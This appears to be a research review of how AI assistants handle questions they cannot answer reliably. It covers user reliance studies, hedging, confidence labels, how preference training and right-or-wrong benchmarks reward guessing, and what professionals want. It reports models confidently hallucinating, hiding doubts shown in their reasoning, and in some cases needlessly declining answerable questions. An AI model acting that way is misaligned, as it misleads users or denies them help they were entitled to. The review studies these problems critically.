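| Automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
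| Automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Without pay, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2% across the three experiments. Participants must have abandoned answers that they would have got right on their own, because the share could not have fallen if they had used the advice only where they would otherwise have declined to answer.

Participants still felt much more confident with the AI than without it. In one experiment, they rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Unpaid participants averaged 76 with the AI and 30 without it, while paid participants averaged 74 with it and 38 without it.

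Unpaid participants with the AI seem to have added very little knowledge of their own. Someone who copied all 18 stored replies could score about 11%, which is no worse than these participants did, because two of the replies contained an answer that the researchers' key accepts. Those answers were green for the turtle in the film *Momo* and white for the football uniform, though the second reply had the wrong trim.

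Pay helped a little. It made participants request advice less often (in the experiment with reminders, 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3), and it raised the accuracy of those with access to the AI by 5 to 7 points in each of the three experiments. It also made them decline somewhat more often in the second and third. The researchers had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of pay on declining, but none of the experiments showed this.

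Even the paid participants would have done better to decline more questions, since declining lost them nothing. When advice appeared automatically, they gave wrong answers to 79% of the questions. At 10 cents a question, that implies an average loss of 39 cents over the six questions, compared with 4 cents for paid participants without the AI.

The study did not include an AI that replies "I don't know". The closest comparison is the group without AI, which declined about a third of the questions and got a little over a quarter right. If an admission returned people to their own judgement, they would do about the same. But it could also make them decline more often by suggesting that the question is hard, or annoy them into guessing. The researchers could test this by replacing the stored replies with admissions.

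The size of the effect also depends on the model being almost always wrong. Newer models answered many of the same questions correctly, and it would often be sensible for people to decline fewer questions when their assistant is usually right. The measure also doesn't capture how firmly people committed to their answers, since the researchers counted even a tentative "green?" as an answer.

### Which faults readers notice

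People could protect themselves from a bad reply if they could see what was wrong with it. In *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments in which crowd workers rated replies to search questions. The researchers had deliberately put faults in some of the replies.

The first experiment used questions that the search system's sources only partly covered, where an assistant might make up the missing information. In one question, a user wants to combine hiking in high mountains with visits to wineries famous for Malbec. The correct reply suggests Mendoza in Argentina, while the false one suggests Penedès in Spain, where nobody produces Malbec. Some replies cited a source, but the sources cited in the false replies did not support them.

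The 96 workers were about as satisfied with false replies as with correct ones, and about as confident that the replies were accurate. A missing or unsuitable source made no significant difference either. Łajewska and colleagues conclude that users cannot recognise factual errors, which is slightly too strong. Their p-value for the effect of errors on perceived correctness was 0.014, below their threshold of 0.05, and the effect varied between questions. Workers may have noticed some errors, but not enough to change how satisfied they were. The researchers also tried to make the errors easy to detect, so errors in real replies could be harder to spot.

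Workers were more satisfied with replies they believed to be correct (a correlation of 0.63), but they were poor judges of which replies were correct. Those who said they knew the topic were no better at telling the versions apart.

In the second experiment, 27 other workers rated replies to broad or debated questions, such as the pros and cons of labelling genetically modified food. Some replies covered several viewpoints equally, some mentioned several but developed only one, and some gave only one. This time the workers rated the incomplete replies lower for diversity and balance, and were less satisfied with them.

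The question may explain much of the difference. Someone who asks for pros and cons and gets only pros can see that half is missing. But another question, in the first experiment, asked what licences and permits a food truck needs. If an assistant can name only three of five required permits and doesn't say so, the list looks complete, and a person who had to ask is unlikely to know about the other two. Unflagged partial answers are probably most dangerous when the user has nothing to compare them with.

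The gap is easier to notice in the reply that gives the ferry fare without saying anything is missing, because that reply never mentions Sundays. Neither experiment shows how much it would help to point out a gap, since none of the replies said that part of the answer was missing.

### Effects of "I'm not sure, but..."

When an assistant hedges, it partly admits that it doesn't know but answers anyway. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested how hedging affects what people do with the answer. The 404 participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources, including the web.

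Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right about four of the questions and wrong about the other four. One of these groups saw answers without hedges. For the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The rest of each answer, including its links to sources, was identical across the three groups.

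| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Correct answers | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – | – |
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 | 3.36 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 | 2.91 |

First-person hedges significantly reduced users' agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy by 9 points compared with plain answers. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. The group without AI gave the same answer as the AI 58.4% of the time, so agreement overstates reliance.

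The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one. Participants must have benefited from being more careful rather than from learning which answers to doubt. In the group that saw first-person hedges, participants reported searching the web themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of plain ones.

An exploratory analysis separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its plain answers were correct 33% of the time, compared with 65% for those without AI. Participants who saw wrong answers with a first-person hedge were correct 52% of the time, still less often than those without AI.

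The first-person hedges also seem to have made participants warier of the AI's unhedged answers. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, participants in that group were right 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that never saw hedges. Impersonal hedges had no such effect. Participants who saw them were right 33% of the time when a wrong answer was unhedged and 48% when it was hedged. An assistant that hedges mainly when it is wrong might therefore do better with impersonal wording, which makes users less wary of its other answers. But these estimates are imprecise, and impersonal hedges also lowered accuracy more when the AI was right, from 95% to 83%.

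These figures allow a rough comparison between a hedged guess and "I don't know". Suppose the assistant answered plainly on the half of the questions it got right and said "I don't know" on the rest, and users then did as well on the rest as the group without AI. They would get about 77% right overall. If the assistant instead gave its wrong answers with a first-person hedge and its right answers plainly, they would get about 72%. With plain answers throughout, the figure is 61%.

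The comparison makes both alternatives look better than they would be in practice, because no assistant can identify exactly which of its answers are wrong. The estimate for "I don't know" replies also assumes that users would look elsewhere. The group without AI searched the web for 93% of the questions, but people who have just read "I don't know" might search less often.

Of the 186 participants who saw hedges, 102 interpreted them as intended, thinking that the system had been unable to answer a particular question, for instance because it had found conflicting information. A few suspected that the system was instead avoiding liability or following a rule about medical advice.

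The wording of a hedge can matter far more than these results suggest. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants relied on an answer only 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Each phrase probably received only about 25 judgements, since every figure is a multiple of 4%, but the difference is still very large. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants gave the same answer as the AI 73% of the time when it used a first-person hedge. Some would have reached that answer anyway, and the hedge came before a detailed explanation with links, which may have restored much of the answer's credibility.

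### Confidence labels and a friendly manner

Some designs display the assistant's confidence separately from its answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested five such "factuality indicators" on 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot's correct or incorrect reply about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The reply came with either no indicator or one of the five, which included a high- or low-confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%) and icons showing sources.

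Participants rated the reply's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average when its stated confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. Correct and incorrect replies also averaged 3.77 and 3.62. Stated confidence therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and neither affected them much. The incorrect replies recommended watering a snake plant every day and starting a drug at five times the correct dose.

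The researchers then revealed whether the reply was correct, and the differences in trust between the types of indicator disappeared. Indicators may still be useful, but they could help only before users know whether the reply is correct, when they are deciding whether to act on it or check it. The experiment did not ask participants to make that decision.

Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after high-confidence indicators and 0.41 after low-confidence ones. Warren and colleagues suggest that people may judge a mistake more harshly after a high-confidence indicator because the indicator led them to expect a correct answer. But high-confidence indicators had made people more favourable at the start, so some of the larger fall may only cancel out that advantage.

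A more basic problem is that people interpret the indicators differently. The researchers also interviewed eight users. Some thought a percentage gave the probability that the reply was correct, while others thought it was the share of the reply that was accurate or came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so she didn't need to. If the ferry assistant put "85% confident" under the €4 fare, the figure might mean that the price is probably current, but the cyclist might conclude that bicycles can probably travel on Sunday.

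The assistant's manner can also affect how closely people examine a reply. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar on chatbots that gave false information. People applied their usual doubts about machines less when the chatbot was more conversational, even when the information was "ridiculously wrong". Verification tools helped make people more sceptical. The experiment did not include admissions of not knowing, but a warm, chatty reply might weaken such an admission by making the information around it more persuasive.

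### When the better-liked reply leaves users worse informed

Nahar and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with hallucinations than with admissions of not knowing, but did not test what people believed afterwards. Kim and colleagues measured both attitudes and accuracy in the same participants. People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the AI than those who saw plain answers, but they got more questions right. A developer who chose the version people were more willing to use would therefore have chosen the one that led to fewer correct answers.

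Whether a guess does harm depends on how often the assistant is right. In that experiment, a correct plain answer raised accuracy by 10.6 percentage points compared with having no AI, while a wrong one lowered it by 31.7. With B as the gain and L as the loss, the ferry model's threshold, L/(B + L), is about 75%. If an assistant is right less often than that on questions like these, people would be better informed if it didn't answer, provided they then behaved like the group without AI. Above the threshold, the reply people prefer would usually be the better one for them too.

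The threshold would differ for other users and questions. A guess does less harm, for example, when the user has nowhere else to look. The threshold is high here partly because a plain answer stopped people from looking for a better one. Participants given a plain answer drew on their own web search for only 19% of their answers, compared with 93% in the group without AI.

A fluent wrong answer does more harm when the user already has some idea of the right one. Suppose the cyclist vaguely remembers a sign at the quay banning bicycles on Sundays. If the assistant says "I don't know", the cyclist may trust that memory or phone to check, but if it says "Yes, the ferry takes bicycles on Sundays", the cyclist may decide the memory was wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants seem to have been misled in this way on questions they would otherwise have answered correctly.

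Users' preferences are more reliable when a reply's faults are visible. In the second experiment by Łajewska and colleagues, workers preferred replies that covered several viewpoints equally, which were also more complete. In the first experiment, workers' satisfaction was not a useful sign of whether a reply was false. A satisfaction score could therefore help a developer find obviously one-sided replies, but would probably miss an invented permit or a wrong Sunday rule.

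In the ferry model, the value of a flagged fare to the day-tripper depended on how many readers would mistake it for a "yes". None of these experiments shows how many would. Hedges and confidence labels are a poor guide, because they accompany an actual answer.

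## What automated graders, training and developers' guidelines reward

Developers use people's preferences to train assistants, so one group's dislike of "I don't know" can shape the replies that everyone else gets. Developers also train models on questions with checkable answers, compare them on benchmarks and use other models to grade their replies. Most of the leading benchmarks reward guessing over saying "I don't know", but OpenAI's published guidelines rank any wrong answer below no answer.

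### How a preference reaches the assistant

Suppose a developer shows people two replies to the ferry question: "Yes, the ferry takes bicycles on Sundays" and "I can't find the Sunday rule." In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, this pair would affect the assistant in three steps (the percentages are invented):

1. People choose between the replies, and 70% pick the guess. None of them is about to travel, and the record of their choices doesn't show whether the ferry really takes bicycles.
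2. A reward model learns to predict such choices by giving each reply a score. To match a 70% preference under the Bradley–Terry model, the guess must score ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, more than the admission.
3. The assistant writes replies to many questions, the reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

The third step can exaggerate the preference. Developers usually add a penalty, weighted by β, that keeps the assistant close to its earlier behaviour. If the assistant was equally likely to write either reply at first, ideal training makes the odds of a guess (0.7/0.3)^(1/β) to 1. The assistant then guesses 84% of the time with β = 0.5 and more than 99.9% of the time with β = 0.1, although 30% of people preferred the admission.

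The result depends on what the raters know. If the developer asks them to check the ferry company's rules first, they may reject the guess, and the same three steps will then train the assistant to admit what it doesn't know.

In March 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reflected user feedback and reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". This doesn't show that feedback taught the model to guess, since removing a needless caveat is an improvement and overly declarative phrasing is the opposite of too much caution. A second update that month cut back on teasers such as "If you want…", but an assistant might use the same words to offer the general bicycle policy after admitting that it can't find the Sunday rule.

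### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that benchmarks lead models to guess even when users' reactions play no part. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading model, to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Part of the argument made by Kalai and colleagues concerns pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Nobody can work out a birthday from a general pattern, so a model has little to go on if the text mentions it only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but they think the usual way of grading models discourages this.

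Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". If two models can answer the same questions, and one says "I don't know" to the rest while the other guesses, the one that guesses will score higher on average. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

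Deducting points for wrong answers changes this. With a penalty k for each error, the average score for answering is:

Score for answering = p − (1 − p)k

This equals zero, the score for "I don't know", when p = k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set k/(1 + k) equal to t and solve for k:

k = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this case, but that would set the threshold at 67%.) The average scores are then as follows:

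| Chance that the answer is right | Right-or-wrong grading | With a penalty of 3 | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.20 | −2.20 | 0 |

This is the ferry model's threshold, L/(B + L), with B, the benefit of a right answer, set to 1. The day-tripper stood to gain 20 minutes or lose 120, so the penalty would be 6 and the threshold 86%. The threshold of about 75% in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment corresponds to a penalty of 3.

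Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold for answering in each question's instructions. Ideally, the penalty for an error would reflect the harm it does, but that harm varies with the user and the task, so developers would struggle to agree on one penalty. If the instructions give the threshold, a single model can do well at every threshold by adjusting when it answers. They also want mainstream benchmarks to adopt the rule, because a few separate hallucination tests would not outweigh the many scores that reward guessing.

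The rule doesn't reward additional information. "I can't find the Sunday rule" earns 0 points, even if the reply adds the €4 fare or the ferry office's phone number. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" doesn't account for replies that hedge, omit details or ask the user a question. They identify an incentive to guess but don't measure how much of models' guessing it causes.

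### Which stage of training makes models guess

Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench from 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. Its main score is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. They compared versions of Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training.

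In the first stage, the model imitated example replies. In the second, it learned from preferences without a separate reward model. Recall mostly improved over these two stages but fell in the third, which rewarded correct answers to mathematical problems and other tasks that a program can check.

Preference training taught the assistant in the ferry example to guess, but here it brought an improvement, so some preference data evidently favour abstaining, or at least don't penalise it. The drop in the third stage fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about right-or-wrong scores, though it comes from a single family of models. Questions that left out necessary context, such as the weight of the dog that needed prednisone, were an exception to the general pattern. Recall on them dropped sharply in the first stage, perhaps because the training examples included few such questions.

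Kirichenko and colleagues also tested two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying. On average, these abstained 24% less than the ordinary models they were built from. They did worse even on mathematical problems, their speciality, when the researchers removed information needed for a solution. One of them, s1.1, answered more questions correctly when it had more room to reason, but its abstention recall stayed the same or got worse.

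The reasoning often contained doubts that did not appear in the final answer, so a user who read only the answer would not know about them. An instruction describing when to abstain improved recall in both kinds of model without a significant increase in unwarranted abstentions, so a company that deploys an assistant can reduce guessing somewhat without retraining it.

The models were current in 2025 or earlier and included GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, so the results are better evidence of how different kinds of training affect models than of how often today's assistants guess.

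### Automated judges

The preferences used in training can also come from a language model, since human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. But even with high overall agreement, models and people could consistently differ on a rare kind of reply, such as an admission of not knowing.

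Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same Chatbot Arena comparisons that users had voted on. The table shows how many percentage points less often each kind of reply won than a normal answer, after adjustment for length, similarity to the question and the type of the rival reply:

| Type of reply | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
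| Technical disclaimer | 9.0 | 5.6 | 12.4 |
| Technical refusal | 20.0 | 19.8 | 29.4 |
| Ethical refusal | 32.2 | 11.5 | 23.2 |

(The figures for users differ slightly from those in Pasch's earlier analysis because the adjustments differ.)

Both judges rated ethical refusals much more favourably than users did. Pasch suggests that their developers had trained them to favour safe behaviour, so they treated refusals on ethical grounds as responsible. The judges showed no such leniency towards technical refusals, which include admissions of not knowing.

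GPT-4o penalized technical refusals about as much as users did, but Llama's penalty was 9 points larger than the users'. Pasch's report of no divergence between judges and users on these refusals is therefore true only of GPT-4o. A developer who replaced human voters with GPT-4o would keep the users' penalty for such admissions, while using Llama would increase it.

The judges also agreed with users in preferring an attempted answer with a disclaimer to a technical refusal. The difference was 11 points for users, 14 for GPT-4o and 17 for Llama, although the two kinds of reply were again answers to different questions.

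Wording mattered more to the automated judges than to users. Across all replies, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity to the question raised the win rate by 3 to 4 points with the judges, but only 0.4 points with users. An automated judge might therefore favour "I can't find a rule about bicycles on the Sunday ferry" over "I don't know" even if users hardly cared. Training with such a judge could produce admissions of ignorance that repeat the question and add nothing else.

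### How often current models guess

In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the firm Artificial Analysis introduced a benchmark that tests how models handle gaps in their knowledge, using factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. At the time, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The best models now do far better, but they differ greatly in how often they guess.

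Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026) defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all replies that were not correct, including partial answers and admissions of not knowing. The lowest rates among leading models were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026).

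A rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are false. The benchmark also has a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and the two figures together imply roughly how each model handled 100 questions:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59 | 65 |
| Wrong | 5 | 17 |
| Partial answer or no answer | 37 | 17 |
| Right-or-wrong score | 59 | 65 |
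| Net score (penalty of 1) | 54 | 48 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 45 | 13 |

(Rounding keeps the columns from adding up to exactly 100.)

Opus gave about six more right answers than Carbon and about thirteen more wrong ones. Opus would score higher under right-or-wrong grading, but Carbon has the higher net score and would lead by a wide margin with a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer. The net score corresponds to a threshold of only 50%, lower than the day-tripper or the participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment would need.

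A model can easily achieve a low hallucination rate by answering almost nothing. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. When a model says it doesn't know something it could have answered correctly, its hallucination rate doesn't rise, and its net score loses only the points the right answer would have earned. Carbon may have been able to answer correctly some of the 37 questions on which it gave a partial answer or said it didn't know.

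AbstentionBench checks for needless abstention by measuring precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were warranted. Kirichenko and colleagues found that precision was generally high in the models they tested. But precision depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model abstains on 60 of 100 unanswerable questions and on 6 of 100 answerable ones. Its precision is 60/66, or 91%. If users instead ask 1,000 answerable questions and 100 unanswerable ones, the same abstention rates produce 60 needless abstentions and 60 warranted ones, and precision falls to 50%.

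The share of answerable questions that a model declines, 6% in this example, is easier to apply to ordinary use. It can be far higher, as with the version of Llama 3.1 that declined 57%. Testers could make a current model such as Carbon answer every question it had declined and count how many it got right.

Even a model that declines only when it should will sometimes say "I don't know" when its answer would have been right. With a threshold of 75%, a model should decline a question it has a 60% chance of answering correctly. Over 100 such questions, it gives up 60 right answers to avoid 40 wrong ones, which makes sense only if wrong answers do enough harm.

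### What developers ask of an assistant that is unsure

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Leaving hedges aside, the ranking compares with the benchmarks and with the users in Nahar and colleagues' experiment like this:

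| Outcome | OpenAI's ranking | Right-or-wrong grading | Grading with a penalty of 3 | Users' satisfaction (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Best | 1 | 1 | About 3.8 |
| No answer | Middle | 0 | 0 | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Wrong answer | Worst | 0 | −3 | About 3.0 |

Users and OpenAI both rank right answers first, but the users preferred a wrong answer to no answer, while OpenAI ranks no answer higher. The users rated single replies without knowing for certain which were false, whereas OpenAI's ranking depends on whether the answer is correct. Training a model only on the users' ratings would work against OpenAI's ranking.

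The ranking doesn't determine when a model should guess, because it doesn't specify how much better one outcome is than another. Penalties of 0.1 and 100 for a wrong answer both put "no answer" in the middle, but the first makes guessing worthwhile above 9% confidence and the second only above 99%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% hallucination rate therefore doesn't prove that the model departs from the ranking. OpenAI adds a rule of thumb to "communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior", and asks for more caution when a mistake could cost money or cause physical harm.

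OpenAI goes further in its examples, favouring admissions that help the user take a next step. In one, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI approves of a reply that admits the label is hard to read and asks for the name of the medication. It rejects both "I can't answer that" and a guess that the pill is ibuprofen. In another, a user who has cheated on their partner asks whether she will ever forgive them. The approved reply admits that it can't predict this and instead offers related information, in the form of general advice on rebuilding trust.

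By default, the Spec also forbids deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. The assistant would violate this default by giving the €4 fare without a caveat if it chose not to mention the missing Sunday rule.

Some admissions of ignorance are untrue because OpenAI makes an exception: it wants the model to reply as if it did not know when a straight answer would reveal protected or dangerous information. For example, if a user tries to confirm a recipe for a chemical weapon, the approved reply is that the assistant isn't aware of any such use. OpenAI expects these cases to be extremely rare in normal use, but a user who suspects that a content rule is behind "I'm not aware of any" will occasionally be right.

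OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarifying how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its release notes. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic similarly asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence and openly admit when it doesn't know something. Anthropic also wants Claude to volunteer information the user would probably want, which supports adding the fare for the day-tripper but not for the tour operator.

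Such documents describe how developers intend their models to behave, and OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured overall compliance at 72% for GPT-4o and 89% for GPT-5 Thinking in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. Those figures cover the whole document, so a model could score well and still guess too often.

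## What professionals want when the assistant does not know

The best evidence on what professionals want comes from an AI research assistant that policy and development professionals used for five months. Most of those interviewed welcomed an "I don't know" that came with a reason, though some wanted more help with their next step, and some users switched to other tools when they saw "I don't know" too often. No published experiment seems to have asked professionals whether they prefer the same "I don't know" with or without extra information. Research on doctors, legal tools and software developers covers narrower questions, such as how accuracy changes when an assistant gives no answer or whether people open suggestions they didn't ask for.

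### What greater effort means

Suppose a lawyer asks a research assistant whether any court in her state has ruled on ending a commercial lease by text message. The assistant finds no ruling. It could say so and stop, or it could make a greater effort to be helpful by adding something (the law here is invented):

| Kind of effort | What the assistant adds |
|---|---|
| Background | "Tenants must give notice in writing." |
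| Inference beyond the sources | "A court would probably treat a text message as writing." |
| Alternative | "A court in the neighbouring state has accepted notice by email." |
| Unrequested suggestion | "You may also want to check the deadline for giving notice." |
| Follow-up question | "Does the lease say how the tenant must give notice?" |

A list of the databases searched isn't in the table, because it explains the admission but adds nothing about leases.

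The lawyer has good reasons to want less of this related information than her client would. She already knows that notice must be in writing. She would have to read the neighbouring court's decision before citing it, because she is responsible for any mistake. An unrequested suggestion can also break her concentration. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), a study of AI support for programmers, cites many findings that interruptions harm people's memory, emotional well-being and current task. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) assumes that experts expect dense replies that put the conclusion first and leave out the basics. This design assumption is plausible, but it is not a finding about professionals at work.

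Expertise also makes incomplete information more useful. The lawyer knows that the neighbouring court's decision doesn't bind a judge in her state but might persuade one, while a tenant could easily take it as permission to send the text. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* describes a study in which explanations of uncertain AI recommendations helped experts but not non-experts.

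Experts may also use the same material differently from junior colleagues. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study of 16 clinicians, the junior ones used an AI system to structure their analysis, while the experts looked for faults in its logic. An uncertain inference might therefore be worth including for an expert who will test it.

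### Policy professionals

*Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) studies AVA, an assistant that answers questions from a library of World Bank reports and cites the relevant pages. When the reports don't support an answer, AVA says it doesn't know, briefly explains why and suggests how to rephrase the question. Over 2,200 people in 116 countries registered, most of them from outside the World Bank, and the researchers interviewed 20.

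The interviewees generally preferred "I don't know" to a speculative answer. One called it "half of the answer" because it pointed to a gap in the research. Another liked that AVA was "a person of few words" and left users to think for themselves. Two saw the reply as a limitation of the system, and one of these two said they would turn to Google if AVA gave it repeatedly.

Several interviewees suggested improvements:

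- One wanted AVA to use related material, such as findings from another region, to help narrow the search by year, mineral or government agency.
- Another found "I don't know" rude and wanted AVA to ask "do you mean?"
- Others wanted it to direct them to web results or other AI tools.

These are mostly requests for a next step. Karnatak and colleagues report no requests for more general background, which fits the idea that professionals already have that background.

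How often AVA admitted a gap also mattered. At first, its library held about 50 reports and it declined between 40% and 70% of queries, and some users left for other tools. The developers then expanded the library to more than 4,000 reports without changing the standard of evidence, and the rate fell to about 10%. Users took the remaining admissions as a sign of caution. Nahar and colleagues similarly found that admissions with an explanation were more acceptable when they were rare. But AVA's users were also getting more answers by then, which alone could have improved their opinion of the assistant.

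The evidence has other limits. Most of the researchers worked for the World Bank or for Nouswise, a company involved in the project, and the interviewees were volunteers. Registered users sent an average of only 1.7 queries each, so many of them may never have seen an "I don't know". AVA always gave a reason and a suggestion when it said it didn't know, so the interviews don't show how professionals would react to "I don't know" alone.

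The figures on time also don't show whether AVA's admissions that it didn't know saved any, because they cover the whole tool. Karnatak and colleagues associate sustained use of AVA with 2.4 to 3.9 hours saved a week, by users' own estimates. That result depends on comparing people who kept using AVA with people who didn't. A comparison that ignored how much people used it found no significant saving.

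### Clinicians

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested how accuracy changes when an AI system withholds part of its advice. In the study, 259 practising clinicians from nine US states each read nine descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and chose treatments. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, alone or in combination.

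The clinicians treated the first three patients without AI. For the other six, one group saw the AI's score for every condition. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores that were likely to mislead, about 89% of which were wrong. The results for those conditions were as follows:

| | No AI | Misleading scores shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
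| Necessary treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferring prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed ones. The increase in missed treatments was statistically significant. Overall accuracy was also lower than without AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

When the AI gave a score for pneumonia and deferred on heart failure, it was in effect giving a partial answer and flagging what was missing. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not mean the patient lacked the condition, but they still missed more treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may have taken the deferral as a negative result anyway, or that the conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily. Even trained readers may therefore make mistakes despite a flag if the rest of the reply draws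 their attention elsewhere.

Experience with AI may help. Clinicians who had already used decision-support software at work missed treatments at a rate only 2 points higher when the AI deferred than when they had no AI. Among the other clinicians, the rate was 13 points higher. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so something other than experience could explain the difference.

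The researchers didn't ask clinicians which version they preferred. The clinicians rated the cases as slightly more difficult when the AI deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 without AI), but the researchers didn't test whether that difference could be due to chance.

In interviews for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, physicians worried that AI gives an answer even where they would remain uncertain. One radiologist complained that the software "will never say that it doesn't know". These physicians seem to want AI to admit when it doesn't know, at least in principle. Nahar and colleagues' participants also wanted this in principle, but still rated such admissions very low.

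Doctors may also be more comfortable with organised facts than with a tentative conclusion. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested AI support for medical emergencies and found that participants had fewer concerns about summaries of the patient's information than about recommendations. They used the summaries to review examination findings and check their own reasoning. One surgical trainee feared going against a recommendation without knowing how accurate it was. When an assistant can't identify the cause of a patient's symptoms, it might therefore be better for it to set out the abnormal results than to suggest a probable diagnosis, though the study did not test this.

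Suggesting more possible diagnoses could also lead to unnecessary tests, such as another blood test for the patient. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee general practitioners in Germany said that language models could broaden the range of possibilities and lead to excessive investigations.

### Withholding advice from people who are not professionals

Two experiments on similar systems used members of the public, so they are weaker evidence about people at work. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people recruited online to judge whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. The AI had been too uncertain to classify any of the 80 photographs by itself. Participants saw different messages with different photographs:

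| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI defers | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | About 56% |
| The AI defers, with its prediction | About 59% |

(The last two figures follow from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report.)

People were most accurate when told only that the AI had deferred. The researchers suggest that this message made them expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder. Also showing them the AI's uncertain prediction removed most of the benefit.

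However, the researchers had chosen the photographs so that the AI was right about exactly half of them, which is no better than chance on a yes-or-no question. The result is a good reason to withhold guesses that unreliable, but a lawyer might still benefit from an inference that was right 80% of the time. Two experts on the wildlife project also tried the task, and both did better when told that the AI had deferred. Their results otherwise differed somewhat from those of the main group, and two people are too few to show what experts need.

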